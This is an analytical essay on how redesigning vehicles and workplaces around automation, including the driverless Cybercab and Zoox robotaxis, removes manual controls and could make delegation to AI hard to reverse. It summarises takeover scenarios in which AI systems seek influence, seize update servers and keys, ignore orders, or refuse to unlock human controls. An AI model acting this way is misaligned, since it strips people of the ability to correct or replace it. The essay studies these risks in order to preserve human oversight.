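# Physical and organizational redesign that removes the means for people to operate systems by hand

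## What makes a system operable by people

A company that automates a vehicle, a warehouse or an office procedure can add the automation to equipment built for people, or it can rebuild the equipment around the automation. Rebuilding often removes what a person would need to step in and do the work. Gatik runs driverless Isuzu box trucks for PepsiCo in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas, according to InsideEVs' *PepsiCo Is Now Moving Soda And Snacks Using Driverless Box Trucks*. An ordinary box truck has a cab, a seat, pedals and a steering wheel, and if these still work after the truck is automated, a driver can climb in and finish the route when the software fails. Nuro's R2X, a small electric delivery vehicle, has no occupant compartment, seats or manual driving controls, according to *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) from NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator,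 so no one can climb in and drive it if it stalls.

NHTSA noted that a remote operator can take over driving the R2X, and understood this to be a fallback. So a person can still steer even this vehicle, but only from offsite controls and over a working data link. Whether a vehicle has a steering wheel is therefore too crude a test of whether people can operate it.

A better account of what makes a system operable by people matters because companies are starting to delegate such systems to AI, giving it both the tasks and the decisions within them. The worry is that redesign could turn this delegation into a ratchet, a process that moves easily one way and hardly at all the other. People who discover that an AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could then no longer take the work back. Most of the available evidence comes from ordinary automation,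 which breaks down but does not work against the people trying to replace it.

### Five conditions

A human-operable interface is the set of controls, displays, spaces and permissions through which people can run a system without the automation that normally runs it. It has to meet five conditions. The right-hand column of the table gives a hypothetical failure of each condition in a self-driving van that still has its steering wheel.

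| Condition | What it requires | How the van could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | People can get to the controls | The cab has only an electronic lock, and the lock is dead |
| Legibility | People can see the state of the system | A cargo panel has taken the place of the windscreen |
| Actuation | What people do reaches the machine | The steering wheel turns, but the road wheels do not |
| Pace | The task fits human speed, strength and numbers | One driver has forty stranded vans to bring in before the food spoils |
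| Permission | People may act without leave from the automation or its vendor | Manual driving needs a code, and the vendor has closed the account |

People cannot operate a system if any one requirement is missing. A driver with a clear view and a working steering wheel still cannot drive a car without the access code.

Operability is also easy to lose in small, sensible steps. At Nuro's request, NHTSA let the company leave the mirrors and the prescribed type of windshield off its driverless vehicle, and waived a limit on how long the backup camera's image stays on. Mirrors help human drivers see, but on a driverless vehicle they only stick out and may hit somebody. The vehicle also had no occupant for the windshield to protect and no driver for the lingering image to distract. But a later owner who wanted to fit a steering wheel would also have to add a seat and a view of the road.

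The conditions differ in how hard they are to restore. A vendor can restore permission by sending a code, while restoring actuation takes parts and a workshop. Even that may be a modest job for the manufacturer. Lambert (2026) reported in *First look at Tesla Cybercab's steering* that Tesla bolts a steering assembly into a pre-production Cybercab, which it built without a steering wheel.

Manual operation also requires staff and skill, which are separate from the interface. *Autonomous vehicles find fixed route delivery role* (China Daily, 2026) describes a parcel outlet in Foshan, China, where couriers used to shuttle parcels between two sites on electric three-wheelers. A driverless van now makes the 3-kilometre run in about 20 minutes, and the outlet estimates that moving parcels between the sites costs about 30 percent less. If the van failed permanently, three-wheelers would still be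 an adequate interface for the job, but the outlet would need people to ride them.

A parcel station in Hangzhou has more than 20 driverless vehicles, each carrying at least 1,500 parcels a day, so at least 30,000 in all. In Foshan, 1,000 parcels could take two or more three-wheeler trips. At that rate, the Hangzhou load would take at least 60 trips. If a round trip takes 40 minutes, that is 40 hours of riding, or five people on eight-hour shifts. This is a rough estimate using figures from two different cities, but it suggests that a larger site would not need many people to replace its driverless vehicles. The station must still be able to find those people, and they must know the way. The subject here is the interface. A firm that keeps all its manual controls but dismisses everyone who knew how to use them has a different problem, which hiring or training may solve without any rebuilding.

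### Stopping, supervising, intervening and replacing

Four other things that people do with automated systems look like operating them.

Stopping is the most familiar way to intervene in a system. An emergency stop, which safety standards regulate in detail, halts a machine but does not let anyone run it. That may be enough for a delivery van at the kerb, but halting a water pump or a payment system does damage in itself. Thomas Herrmann, who studies the design of work with computers, observes in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) that costly interruptions and slow restarts lead people to let the process run or improvise around it.

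Supervising means watching a system and judging whether it is doing well. The Foshan courier loads the driverless van, closes the cargo door and taps "depart" on a phone. "Once it's set, I don't have to watch it all the way," the courier told China Daily. Someone who watched the whole trip on a screen could see how the van was doing but would still have no means of driving it.

Intervening is closer to operating, and Herrmann has developed the idea most fully, under the name "intervenability". An intervention is a temporary, unplanned change to what an automated process does, after which the automation resumes. Herrmann's main example is a car that parks itself. The driver can pause the manoeuvre until a group of small children has passed, or steer by hand for a moment to keep the car off the soil around a tree. People can also intervene in single decisions. When an AI component in a warehouse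 system reorders goods, a person can change the quantity or delay the order until a storm has passed. Herrmann wants designers to build interfaces for intervention because the usual alternatives are poor. For example, some truck drivers switch off a brake assistant that reacts wrongly to cars joining the motorway, then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a set time would avoid this.

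Steering around the tree by hand counts as operating while it lasts, so intervention and operation overlap. They differ in what the automation does in the meantime. In Herrmann's scheme, it stays active in the background, ready to take over, and the designers may even let it end an intervention that could lead to danger. That feature is sensible in a system that people basically trust, which is the kind Herrmann has in mind. Herrmann writes that if users had to correct a system repeatedly, it would be better to replace or reconfigure it. For people who have stopped trusting the system, the same feature is a defect, because they have control only while the software allows it. Operating, as defined above, has to work without any involvement from the automation.

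Replacing the AI that runs a machine means installing different software. The R2X needs an automated or remote driver, but its bodywork doesn't require the program it has now. This considerably weakens the worry about ratchets, because a machine without manual controls commits its owner to automation in general, not necessarily to one AI. But replacement requires a trustworthy substitute that fits the machine, and until one is ready, the machine either sits idle or keeps running under the old program.

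### Controls that work only through a computer

Some machines have a full set of controls that are useless without a computer. The extreme case is a fighter aircraft deliberately designed to be unstable, such as the Typhoon. Eurofighter's *Aerodynamic Characteristics* explains that the lift from the wings, the small foreplanes and the body adds up to a force at one point along the aircraft's length. If that point is ahead of the centre of gravity, any small rise of the nose produces extra lift in front, which pushes the nose up further. The Typhoon is unstable in this way below the speed of sound. Above it, the point moves behind the centre of gravity and the aircraft becomes stable. The instability gives the aircraft more agility, less drag and more lift, but according to Eurofighter, pilots react too slowly to control such an aircraft unaided.

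The X-29 was an American experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. Its computers sensed speed and attitude and adjusted the control surfaces with up to 40 commands a second, according to NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021). Christian Gelzer, chief historian at the NASA centre that tested it, told CNN that it was "unflyable – literally – without a digital flight computer on board". Its pilots found that it handled well when the computers were working.

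Whether the X-29's pilots operated it depends on which automation is removed. They had access, instruments and permission, and they chose where the aircraft went, so it would be odd to say that nobody was flying it. But their controls acted through the computer, and they could not have kept pace without it, since nobody can make 40 corrections a second. A person could therefore fly the X-29 without an autopilot but not without its stabilising computers. Similarly, if an AI chose the route while a separate flight computer kept the aircraft steady, the pilot could still fly it after the AI was removed, but not if the AI did both jobs.

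Each of the X-29's three digital computers had an analog backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on. If two failed, the system switched to the analog computers, and it could keep working after losing one of those as well. NASA judged total failure to be about as likely as a mechanical failure in a conventional system. The task was too fast for people, so the engineers added a second set of machines of a different kind. This is probably the only sort of backup possible when a system is too fast for people to operate, and it protects against a bad program only if the program cannot reach it.

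Steer-by-wire creates a milder version of the problem in ordinary cars. In a conventional car, a shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, so the driver can still turn them, with more effort, if the power assistance fails. Steer-by-wire removes the shaft and sends the driver's movements as electrical signals. Autorevue's *Steer-by-Wire* (2026) reported in October that buyers of the Mercedes EQS can order it, for an extra €3,000 in Austria. In China, the mechanical connection became optional in July 2026, according to All About Industries. A new international guideline, ISO's *Road vehicles — Steer-by-wire systems — System safety guidelines* (2026), covers "manual driving where the driver holds the steering wheel". That description is fair, because the driver of such a car meets all five conditions while everything works.

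However, the driver now also depends on electric power, a signal path, software and motors. Mercedes-Benz gives the EQS two signal paths, and if both fail, the car can still change direction by steering its rear axle and braking single wheels. Mercedes-Benz also still offers the EQS with conventional electromechanical steering. The Chinese rules, according to Gasgoo's *Mandatory National Standard for Automotive Steering Released, Effective July 1*, prescribe how a car must respond when it loses power or the control signal, and how it must warn the driver of an ageing energy store. The Chinese carmaker NIO estimates that its own system loses steering 4.5 times per billion hours, which Global China EV converts to once in more than 25,000 years. At that rate, a million cars each driven for an hour a day would have one or two failures a year.

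That rate is reassuring about parts that fail by chance, one car at a time, but it doesn't cover a faulty update, which could reach every car in a fleet on the same day. Two signal paths are no protection if both run the faulty code. The same goes for a self-driving program that can control the steering motors. A steering shaft lets the driver turn the road wheels whatever the software does. In a car without one, the driver's control depends on whether the engineers made it impossible for the driving program to interfere with the path from the steering wheel to the motors, which the driver cannot tell by looking at the wheel.

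### Forms of removal

Designers and managers take away the means of manual operation in five main ways.

- They leave the controls out. In September 2026 Lidl and the truck company Einride put a truck with no cab on public roads in Germany, as Salisbury (2026), in *Lidl and Einride put Germany's first cab-less electric truck on public roads*, reported. The motive is often plain economy. Glucker, in *The Future Of Trucking Might Not Even Have A Driver's Cab*, describes an autonomous hauler that its maker, Humble Robotics, promotes as 20 percent lighter than a traditional semi, partly because it does not have to accommodate people.
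- They gate the controls, so that a wheel or a switch is there but does nothing until software or a company unlocks it. Here permission is what fails, and the equipment may look complete.
- They shut people out of the space. A storage hall without aisles or walkways can be full of goods that nobody is able to reach on foot.
- They delete checkpoints, the steps at which a process waits for a person to approve, change or refuse. In Herrmann's warehouse example one AI component decides to reorder an item and another can choose the supplier and book the transport. Herrmann insists on a human review in between. Taking it out needs no building work at all, perhaps only a changed setting.
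- They close a whole manual system that ran alongside the automated one, as when an exchange shuts its trading floor or a shop stops taking cash. The automated system stays exactly as it was, so an inspector who examined only that system would find nothing missing.

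## The argument that redesign makes delegation to AI hard to undo

Owners can in principle reverse all of these removals. They can cut aisles into a storage hall, put an approval step back into a workflow or reopen a trading floor. The claim that redesign acts as a ratchet is therefore a claim about cost, competition and time. It rests on five premises:

1. The largest gains from automation come from redesigning equipment and work around it, not from swapping a machine for a worker.
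2. Competition rewards those who redesign.
3. Redesign removes one or more of the five conditions of operability: access, legibility, actuation, pace and permission.
4. Restoring the missing conditions costs more than any single owner will pay.
5. People then lack a remedy if the AI proves misaligned.

Premise 1 comes from economic history. Premises 2 and 5 closely resemble claims in three accounts of how people could lose control to AI: *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, who used to run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI; *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch; and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. These accounts concern delegated decisions and lost influence, not physical features such as steering wheels or aisles. Premises 3 and 4 are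 a reconstruction. They give a physical reason why delegation might be hard to undo, and none of the three accounts depends on them.

### What factories gained from electric motors

The usual example for premise 1 is the electrification of American factories, on which the economic historian Paul David wrote several studies. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the engineering. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even when most machines were idle, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

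The first factories to adopt electric motors replaced only the engine and kept the old shafts, belts, pulleys and rows of machines. Steam remained cheaper for plants that used a lot of power. Later, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even the largest savings lowered those costs by less than 1 percent.

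The larger gains came when owners put a motor on every machine, a method called unit drive, and removed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space where the belts had been. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. He was summarising manufacturers' accounts, and those disappointed by their conversions may have been less likely to report their results.

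David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found a matching jump in the national figures. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, as unit drive spread, it grew by more than 5 percent a year on the same measure. Besides motors, they credit changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. The surge supports premise 1 but does not show how much of the gain came from the rebuilding. Swapping can also pay well on its own, as it apparently does for the parcel outlet in Foshan.

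Electrification was slow, too. An electric motor probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, but unit drive became the most common method only around the 1920s. David and Wright attribute the delay largely to old plants that still worked and were unprofitable to replace. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that kept its line shafts until 1962. If AI follows this pattern, redesign will come mainly with new buildings and new fleets. Older sites that people can still run would survive for years as an unplanned reserve, though in a fast-growing industry they would soon be a small share.

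The same history counts against premise 3. In the old factories, workers changed a machine's speed by shifting a belt to another pulley, and they usually had only two or three speeds to choose from. Many of the new motors offered a continuous range, and David and Wright list more room for workers' discretion among the benefits of unit drive. Redesign does not in itself remove the means of operating machines by hand. The factories of the 1920s still had operators, and their builders had good reason to give those operators good controls. The designer of a driverless van or an unstaffed warehouse has no such reason, so premise 3 is plausible only for redesign that removes the operators.

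### Competition and the loss of a remedy

Kulveit and colleagues state premise 2 most directly. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that cede control to AI, possibly so far that they can no longer compete. An AI works without rest, and a firm can copy it for the price of the computing. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and workers to stop investing in human skills as soon as they see automation coming, so people's ability to do the work starts to decline before the AI arrives.

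Critch makes a similar point with a story in which software that advises managers gradually takes over their work, and companies that decline to use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in sectors such as materials, construction and utilities, come to trade mainly with one another. They form what Critch calls a "production web", which can run with no input from companies outside it. In one version, countries that regulate these companies strictly end up loosening their rules or losing ground to more permissive countries. Christiano likewise expects states that "put on the brakes" to fall behind economically and militarily.

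All of this concerns pressure to delegate decisions. The pressure to go further and remove the controls may be weaker, because a firm that hands all its routing and driving to an AI gets much of the benefit even if its vans keep their steering wheels.

The three accounts differ more on premise 5. Kulveit and colleagues warn of an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, and their argument does not assume that any single AI is misaligned. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army and the police. If AI meets these needs instead, people lose the leverage that came with being needed. Manual controls would hardly help, because a steering wheel gives drivers no bargaining power if no company needs them to drive.

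Critch comes closer to discussing manual operation. In the story, people realise too late that the companies' aims conflict with their own survival. By then the facilities are too "pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs" for anyone to stop them. In the version with the permissive countries, some people ask their governments to shut the web down and return to more human-centred production. The governments find no way to do this without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. Critch does not say whether the factories still have control panels. But people who could run some of the factories themselves would depend less on the companies, so premises 3 and 4 could add something to Critch's account.

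Christiano argues that training might produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as doing so gains them more of it. Christiano expects a time when people "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together. Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate. If this is right, the ability to run essential services by hand is useful even when nobody uses it, because it delays the point at which these systems would benefit from misbehaving.

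Christiano doubts that people could withstand such a failure without a large, deliberate effort to depend less on the machines, and says this effort might be very expensive. Premise 4 is the stronger prediction that owners will not make the effort, because each would pay for a fallback that mostly benefits others.

These are arguments and invented scenarios, not observations, and Christiano calls any precise vision of catastrophe highly unlikely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the worry in a form that is easier to check against real cases. An organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The test is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". According to the analysis, organisations can avoid this problem if they keep independent fallback systems and human expertise, and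 test how they would make the transition.

### Objections

When a driving program has an ordinary software fault, the sensible remedy is usually to install a different program or return to an earlier version, and neither requires a steering wheel.

In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why it would be hard to take work back from AI. People may have nothing comparably efficient to delegate to instead, and if things have gone badly enough, the AI systems may have "grabbed the machinery" through which people could have chosen a replacement. For a fleet of vans, that machinery would include the update servers, the cryptographic keys that approve new software and the accounts of the staff who hold those keys. Critch adds that shutting down a particular AI system or company may not be enough, since competition can push its successors in the same direction.

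Seizure of the machinery is the only clear reason to keep manual controls. If the problem is that nothing else matches the AI's efficiency, manual operation is even less efficient, and a firm under competitive pressure will not choose it either. The objection therefore succeeds wherever the owner has a trustworthy substitute for the AI and can still install it.

A capable AI could also rebuild the missing controls. An automated factory could presumably make thousands of steering kits like the one for Tesla's Cybercab. Owners could accept this hardware from an AI that they would never allow to drive, because a steering column is much easier to check than a driving program. A mechanic can take the column apart, put it back and watch the road wheels turn. However, making and fitting 10,000 kits would probably take months, and the suspect AI must not control the factory that makes them.

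Some controls are dangerous to keep, such as a steering wheel that a passenger can grab in a moving robotaxi. Removing equipment also made the electrified factories safer. Their belts had run between floors through holes in the ceilings, and fire could spread through these holes. Once wires replaced the belts, owners could close the holes, and Devine reports that many paid lower fire insurance premiums. Safety benefits like these accrue every day, whereas a manual fallback helps only in a rare emergency, so it may well be right to leave the wheel out of a single vehicle. As a compromise, owners could keep the wheel behind a mechanically locked panel or store detachable steering kits at the depot. A software lock would keep passengers away from the wheel just as well, but the AI might then control the lock.

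The last objection is that control over a system's goals matters more than the ability to operate it by hand. The head of a delivery company does not drive the vans, but decides which customers to serve and how much to spend. Christiano describes how such authority could fail: military leaders issue an order, the automated forces ignore it, and the leaders' response runs into the same problem. Company heads have so far been able to count on other people to carry out their instructions. If only the AI can carry them out, the head's control lasts only as long as the AI complies.

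Still, the objection is right that setting an AI's goals matters more than keeping manual controls. People who succeed in setting those goals will seldom need to operate systems by hand, and 10,000 drivers have very little control if they have no say in the company's purpose. Manual controls are a safeguard in case people fail to set the goals properly.

### Two fleets of vans

Suppose two companies each own 10,000 delivery vans, and the same AI drives both fleets for 16 hours a day. One company's vans have steering wheels, pedals and a clear view of the road, and the steering works without the AI. The other company's vans have none of these features. One morning, both companies learn that the AI has been pursuing aims of its own.

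If the vans carry garden furniture, both companies can park them and wait. To stop the vans, they need only a control that the AI cannot block, such as a switch that cuts power to the motors. If last year's software is trustworthy, both can reinstall it and resume work, and the steering wheels are useful mainly for fetching a few stranded vans.

The two fleets fare differently if the vans carry food and medicine and the only trustworthy substitute for the AI needs three months of adaptation and testing. Suppose the company whose vans have steering wheels can put 1,000 drivers to work for eight hours a day. They would provide 8,000 hours of driving, 5 percent of the 160,000 that the AI provided. That is far too little for normal business, but it might cover the medicine and some of the food, while the other company's vans deliver nothing until the new software is ready.

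The difference is greatest if every available AI is suspect. This could happen if the fault came from a training method that all developers use. Rival programs might then share it, and so might older versions that never had the opportunity to act on it. In that case there is no date for a replacement, and the vans can be used only if people drive them by hand.

A network failure can have the same effect for a while, even if the AI is perfectly trustworthy. If the vans need a data link to drive themselves, both fleets stop. Without the link, remote operators cannot help and neither company can send out new software. Technicians could go from van to van with a cable if they have a program that runs without the network, but drivers could set off at once in any van that still has manual controls.

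People would need to know how to drive to operate the vans by hand. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of dependence on AI, predicts that skills come back far more slowly than they fade. In the model, a society that delegates for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover. That seems much too pessimistic for van driving as long as many people still drive their own cars, but less so if they had all stopped. The paper recommends "fire drills" in which people do the work without AI, and a delivery company could easily run them with a few vans a week.

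The fallback also needs little equipment. A thousand drivers working in two shifts can fill only 500 vans, so the other 9,500 steering wheels are useless until the company finds more drivers. The company could do just as much in the first weeks with wheels in only one van in twenty, if those vans were in the right places. This weakens premise 4, because an owner who wants to restore a minimal service does not have to pay to convert the whole fleet.

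The company whose vans have no steering wheels might not have to convert them. It could rent 500 ordinary vans, as long as somebody nearby still has them. A single fleet without steering wheels is mostly a risk to its owner and customers. For delegation to become hard to undo, competitors and rental firms would have to give up their steering wheels too.

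## Road vehicles without steering wheels or pedals

Two American companies, Zoox and Tesla, carry passengers in cars that have no steering wheel or pedals. Amazon's Zoox was testing its carriage-style robotaxi with passengers in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco in July 2026, according to Carrier Management (2026). Tesla began commercial service with its two-seat Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day and estimated in its notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), that there were about 1,000 Cybercabs.

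Both companies have left out the driver's controls. Tesla has added a substitute to the Cybercab, a touchscreen joystick that works only after the company unlocks it, so the car is a good case for judging how useful such a control is.

### Stopping the car

A Cybercab passenger who wants to get out early can touch "Pull Over" on the screen or press a Stop button between the ceiling lights. According to Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026), the car responds to either request by stopping at the side of the road as soon as it safely can, which may take a while on a highway. If it doesn't stop, or if the passenger is in immediate danger, the passenger can pull the door lever all the way up. This releases the door mechanically, but software apparently still controls how the car stops. The car ends the trip and stops in its lane, though at highway speed it may pull over instead.

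A Zoox passenger's main recourse is to talk to someone at a remote centre. When NHTSA allowed Zoox to demonstrate the vehicles on public roads, it noted that remote assistants would monitor the operation and that passengers could reach the centre by audio at any time. Zoox told the regulator that it keeps direct control of the fleet and could therefore resolve any safety concern quickly. This is a reasonable answer to a fault in one car, but less so to a fault in Zoox's own systems.

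People outside a Cybercab have a more reliable way of stopping it. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) advises police and firefighters to ask Tesla by phone to immobilise the car, to block it in with obstacles its cameras can see, and to chock the wheels. The car also parks if a door is open or a seat belt is unbuckled. If necessary, responders can cut a cable called the First Responder Loop, which carries the current that keeps the main battery connected to the motor. Cutting it removes power from the motor regardless of what the software does.

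The easiest place to cut the cable is under the hood, but while the car has power, Tesla has to open the hood remotely or send a team. If the car has no power, responders can release the hood with a 48-volt supply (12 volts is not enough). They can also reach a second cutting point, behind the trim on the right-hand side of the cabin, with tools and without Tesla's help. A Cybercab therefore has an emergency stop that doesn't depend on its driving program or on Tesla, although using it damages the car.

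### The touchscreen joystick

Stopping a car in the middle of a junction can make things worse, because somebody then has to move it. Tesla would rather do this remotely, Gizmodo reported, but people can also move an operable Cybercab with onboard controls. Two riders found these controls when the touchscreen showed a mode normally hidden from passengers, but neither could make the car move. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* describes a grey box that the user apparently swipes up and down to go forwards and back, and left and right to turn. There are also stop and horn buttons. The other half of the screen shows the car's camera view, according to TechSpot.

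To unlock the joystick, a uniformed responder contacts Tesla and holds a badge or other official identification up to a camera on the pillar behind the door. A Tesla representative then checks the responder's identity and grants access to the controls, according to the company's plan for responders, quoted in SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*. Tesla says in its rescue sheet that the joystick is meant for briefly moving the car to a safer place.

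The joystick does fairly well on three of the five conditions of operability. Access is usually easy, since the doors open with an outside button and should unlock automatically after a crash. Legibility is adequate for driving slowly to the kerb, because the responder has a windscreen and a camera picture, though no mirrors. Pace is not a problem for one person moving one car a few metres, but it would be if that person had to cross a city by dragging a finger over a screen.

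The Cybercab's touchscreen and its ability to move both depend on a small 48-volt electrical system. Tesla warns that this system may be dead after a collision, and advises against reconnecting it then because of the risk of fire. Responders cannot push the car instead, because it has to be in neutral and the parking brake comes on if the power fades or the car rolls faster than 5 miles per hour. A Cybercab that has crashed badly will probably need a tow truck.

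Permission is the weakest point, because the responder needs a working connection to Tesla, an employee who is free to answer, and that employee's consent. A passing mechanic or a bus driver stuck behind the car has no badge to show, though either could presumably work the joystick as well as a police officer.

The car's power and the ability to get permission by phone are likely to fail in different emergencies. After a crash, the phone usually works, but the car may have no power. In a blackout, the car still has its own battery, but the mobile network may be down, or hundreds of people may be calling the same number.

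| What people do with a Cybercab | Who can do it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it to pull over | Passenger | Driving software that responds |
| Pull the door lever fully | Passenger | Driving software that reacts to the open door |
| Cut the First Responder Loop | Responder | Tools, and a way to reach the cable |
| Drive it with the joystick | Responder in uniform | Tesla's approval, an operable car and 48-volt power |
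| Push it a short distance | Responder in uniform | Tesla's help, neutral gear and 48-volt power |
| Winch it onto a truck | Tow crew | Equipment that keeps all four wheels off the ground |

If the AI that drives the car were misaligned, cutting the cable and winching the car away would still work. The joystick might not, because its commands pass through the car's computers, as in a car with steer-by-wire. An AI that controlled Tesla's support system could also refuse every request to unlock the joystick. Even with Tesla's full cooperation, people could use the joystick to clear a road but not to run a taxi service.

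### Putting the steering wheel back

The Cybercabs that Tesla fits with a steering wheel for testing have steer-by-wire and electronic accelerator and brake pedals. To help responders who may need to cut into these cars, Tesla's emergency guide also lists extra low-voltage wiring, extra supports for the steering column, and a driver's front airbag inside the steering wheel. Passengers cannot secure a child seat on the driver's side. The hazards to responders are otherwise the same as in the ordinary Cybercab.

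This is close to a complete list of the parts needed to add the missing controls, and it is short. Tesla has not had to redesign the body, and it already has a supply of at least some of the parts. Another firm could presumably copy the steering column and pedals, but they would not work until the car's software accepted their signals. The owner of a converted car might therefore still need the manufacturer's permission to use them.

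### How a car without controls becomes legal

No American authority approves a car's design before the car goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards, as Lambert (2026) explains in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*. By law, a manufacturer may not issue the certificate if, taking reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading.

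Most of the standards assume that the car has a driver. Standard 135, on brakes, dates from 1995 and includes the requirement that "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." Other standards deal with mirrors, windscreen wipers and turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. These rules are meant to make human driving safe, and they protect people's ability to drive by hand mostly as a side effect. They do not address whether every car should have a human driver in reserve.

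Zoox itself certified in 2022 that its robotaxi met federal safety standards, NHTSA opened an investigation, and the two sides were at a standstill for about two years, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Zoox still maintained that its reading of the standards had been reasonable, but it acknowledged that, in NHTSA's view, even a driverless vehicle needs hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors. In June 2025 it asked for an exemption to demonstrate the vehicles. NHTSA granted the exemption on 4 August 2025 and closed the investigation, on condition that Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met all the standards.

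To charge fares, Zoox needed a different exemption, under a regulation called Part 555. According to NHTSA, this regulation lets a manufacturer sell a limited number of vehicles that do not meet the standards, mainly to test new technology. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026). Zoox can therefore put at most 5,000 vehicles into service under this exemption.

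The grant exempts Zoox from parts of eight standards, which cover windscreen defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, protection from the car's interior in an impact, window glass and occupant protection in a crash. None is a steering standard. NHTSA (2026) granted the application on the ground that the standards would prevent Zoox from selling a vehicle that is, overall, at least as safe as one that complies.

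NHTSA has kept a good deal of control over Zoox's fleet. It issues "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as Zoox's driving system matures, and it requires all remote operators to be in the United States. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told reporters that the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw major safety problems. Zoox also needs state and local approval to charge for rides. The legal permission is therefore easy to take back, at least on paper. But the vehicles have no manual controls, so if NHTSA withdrew the exemption, Zoox could not carry passengers in them or switch to human drivers.

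### The proposal to drop the brake pedal

NHTSA is also changing the standards themselves. In June 2026 it proposed applying the rules on foot-operated brakes and hand- or foot-operated parking brakes only to vehicles with manual driving controls. It had already made similar proposals about gear selectors, wipers and defrosters. Once these changes are complete, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

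The revised standards matter more for reversibility than the Zoox grant. An exemption expires and is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, while the revised standards would let a manufacturer build as many cars without manual controls as it could sell. An operator in trouble might then find few ordinary cars left to rent.

Under NHTSA's proposal, these cars would still have to stop within the same distances as other cars. Manufacturers could not rely solely on an outside signal to apply the brakes; an on-board system would also have to be able to do so. This would protect passengers if the data link failed, but it would not prevent the on-board driving program from misusing the brakes. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA concedes the proposal does not address whether a car brakes appropriately in a given situation. The agency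 is working on separate standards for that.

The safety reason for leaving out the pedal is that passengers could use it to interfere with the driving. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a passenger who disturbs the automated system by pressing the pedal, whether by accident or on purpose.

AAMVA (2026), the association of motor-vehicle and traffic-enforcement administrators in the United States and Canada, replied that first responders have always relied on manual controls to handle vehicles safely in emergencies, and need them most when a car has stopped working. It asked NHTSA to keep manual brake controls inside the car that override other commands in an emergency. It also objected to NHTSA taking "no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop, and argued that the agency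 should settle this before it removes the requirement for a pedal.

The Transportation Trades Department (2026), a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal. It cited a July letter from NHTSA to developers that described driverless cars driving into emergency scenes or blocking ambulances and firefighters.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The danger from passengers is an argument against a pedal that anyone can press at any time. A locked panel would address that danger, whether it covered a pedal or a steering wheel. But if the critics' main worry is cars that block the road, they are asking for the wrong control. A brake pedal would not help responders clear a stalled robotaxi, because they need to release the brakes, steer and make the car roll. A rule that every driverless car must let a responder do these things without the company's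 help would meet the critics' concern better than a pedal, and it would not require a conventional driver's seat.

### Tesla's claim that the Cybercab already complies

Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable standard instead of asking for an exemption or waiting for the new rules. That would free Tesla from the limit that applies to Zoox. Texas did not test the claim, and its authorization of driverless services relies on companies to attest that their vehicles meet the state's requirements. The city of Austin mostly coordinates and prepares for emergencies, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* (2026).

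NHTSA opened its audit on the day the service began. It said it supported automated vehicles and was overhauling the standards, but that the existing ones remained in force until it had finished. On 10 September it issued a special order, a legal demand containing 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. Incomplete or untruthful answers could cost the company up to $139 million. In one request, NHTSA asked which standards Tesla considers inapplicable to a car without a driver. Tesla's main defence is probably that some standards do not apply to such a car, which resembles the position that Zoox gave up.

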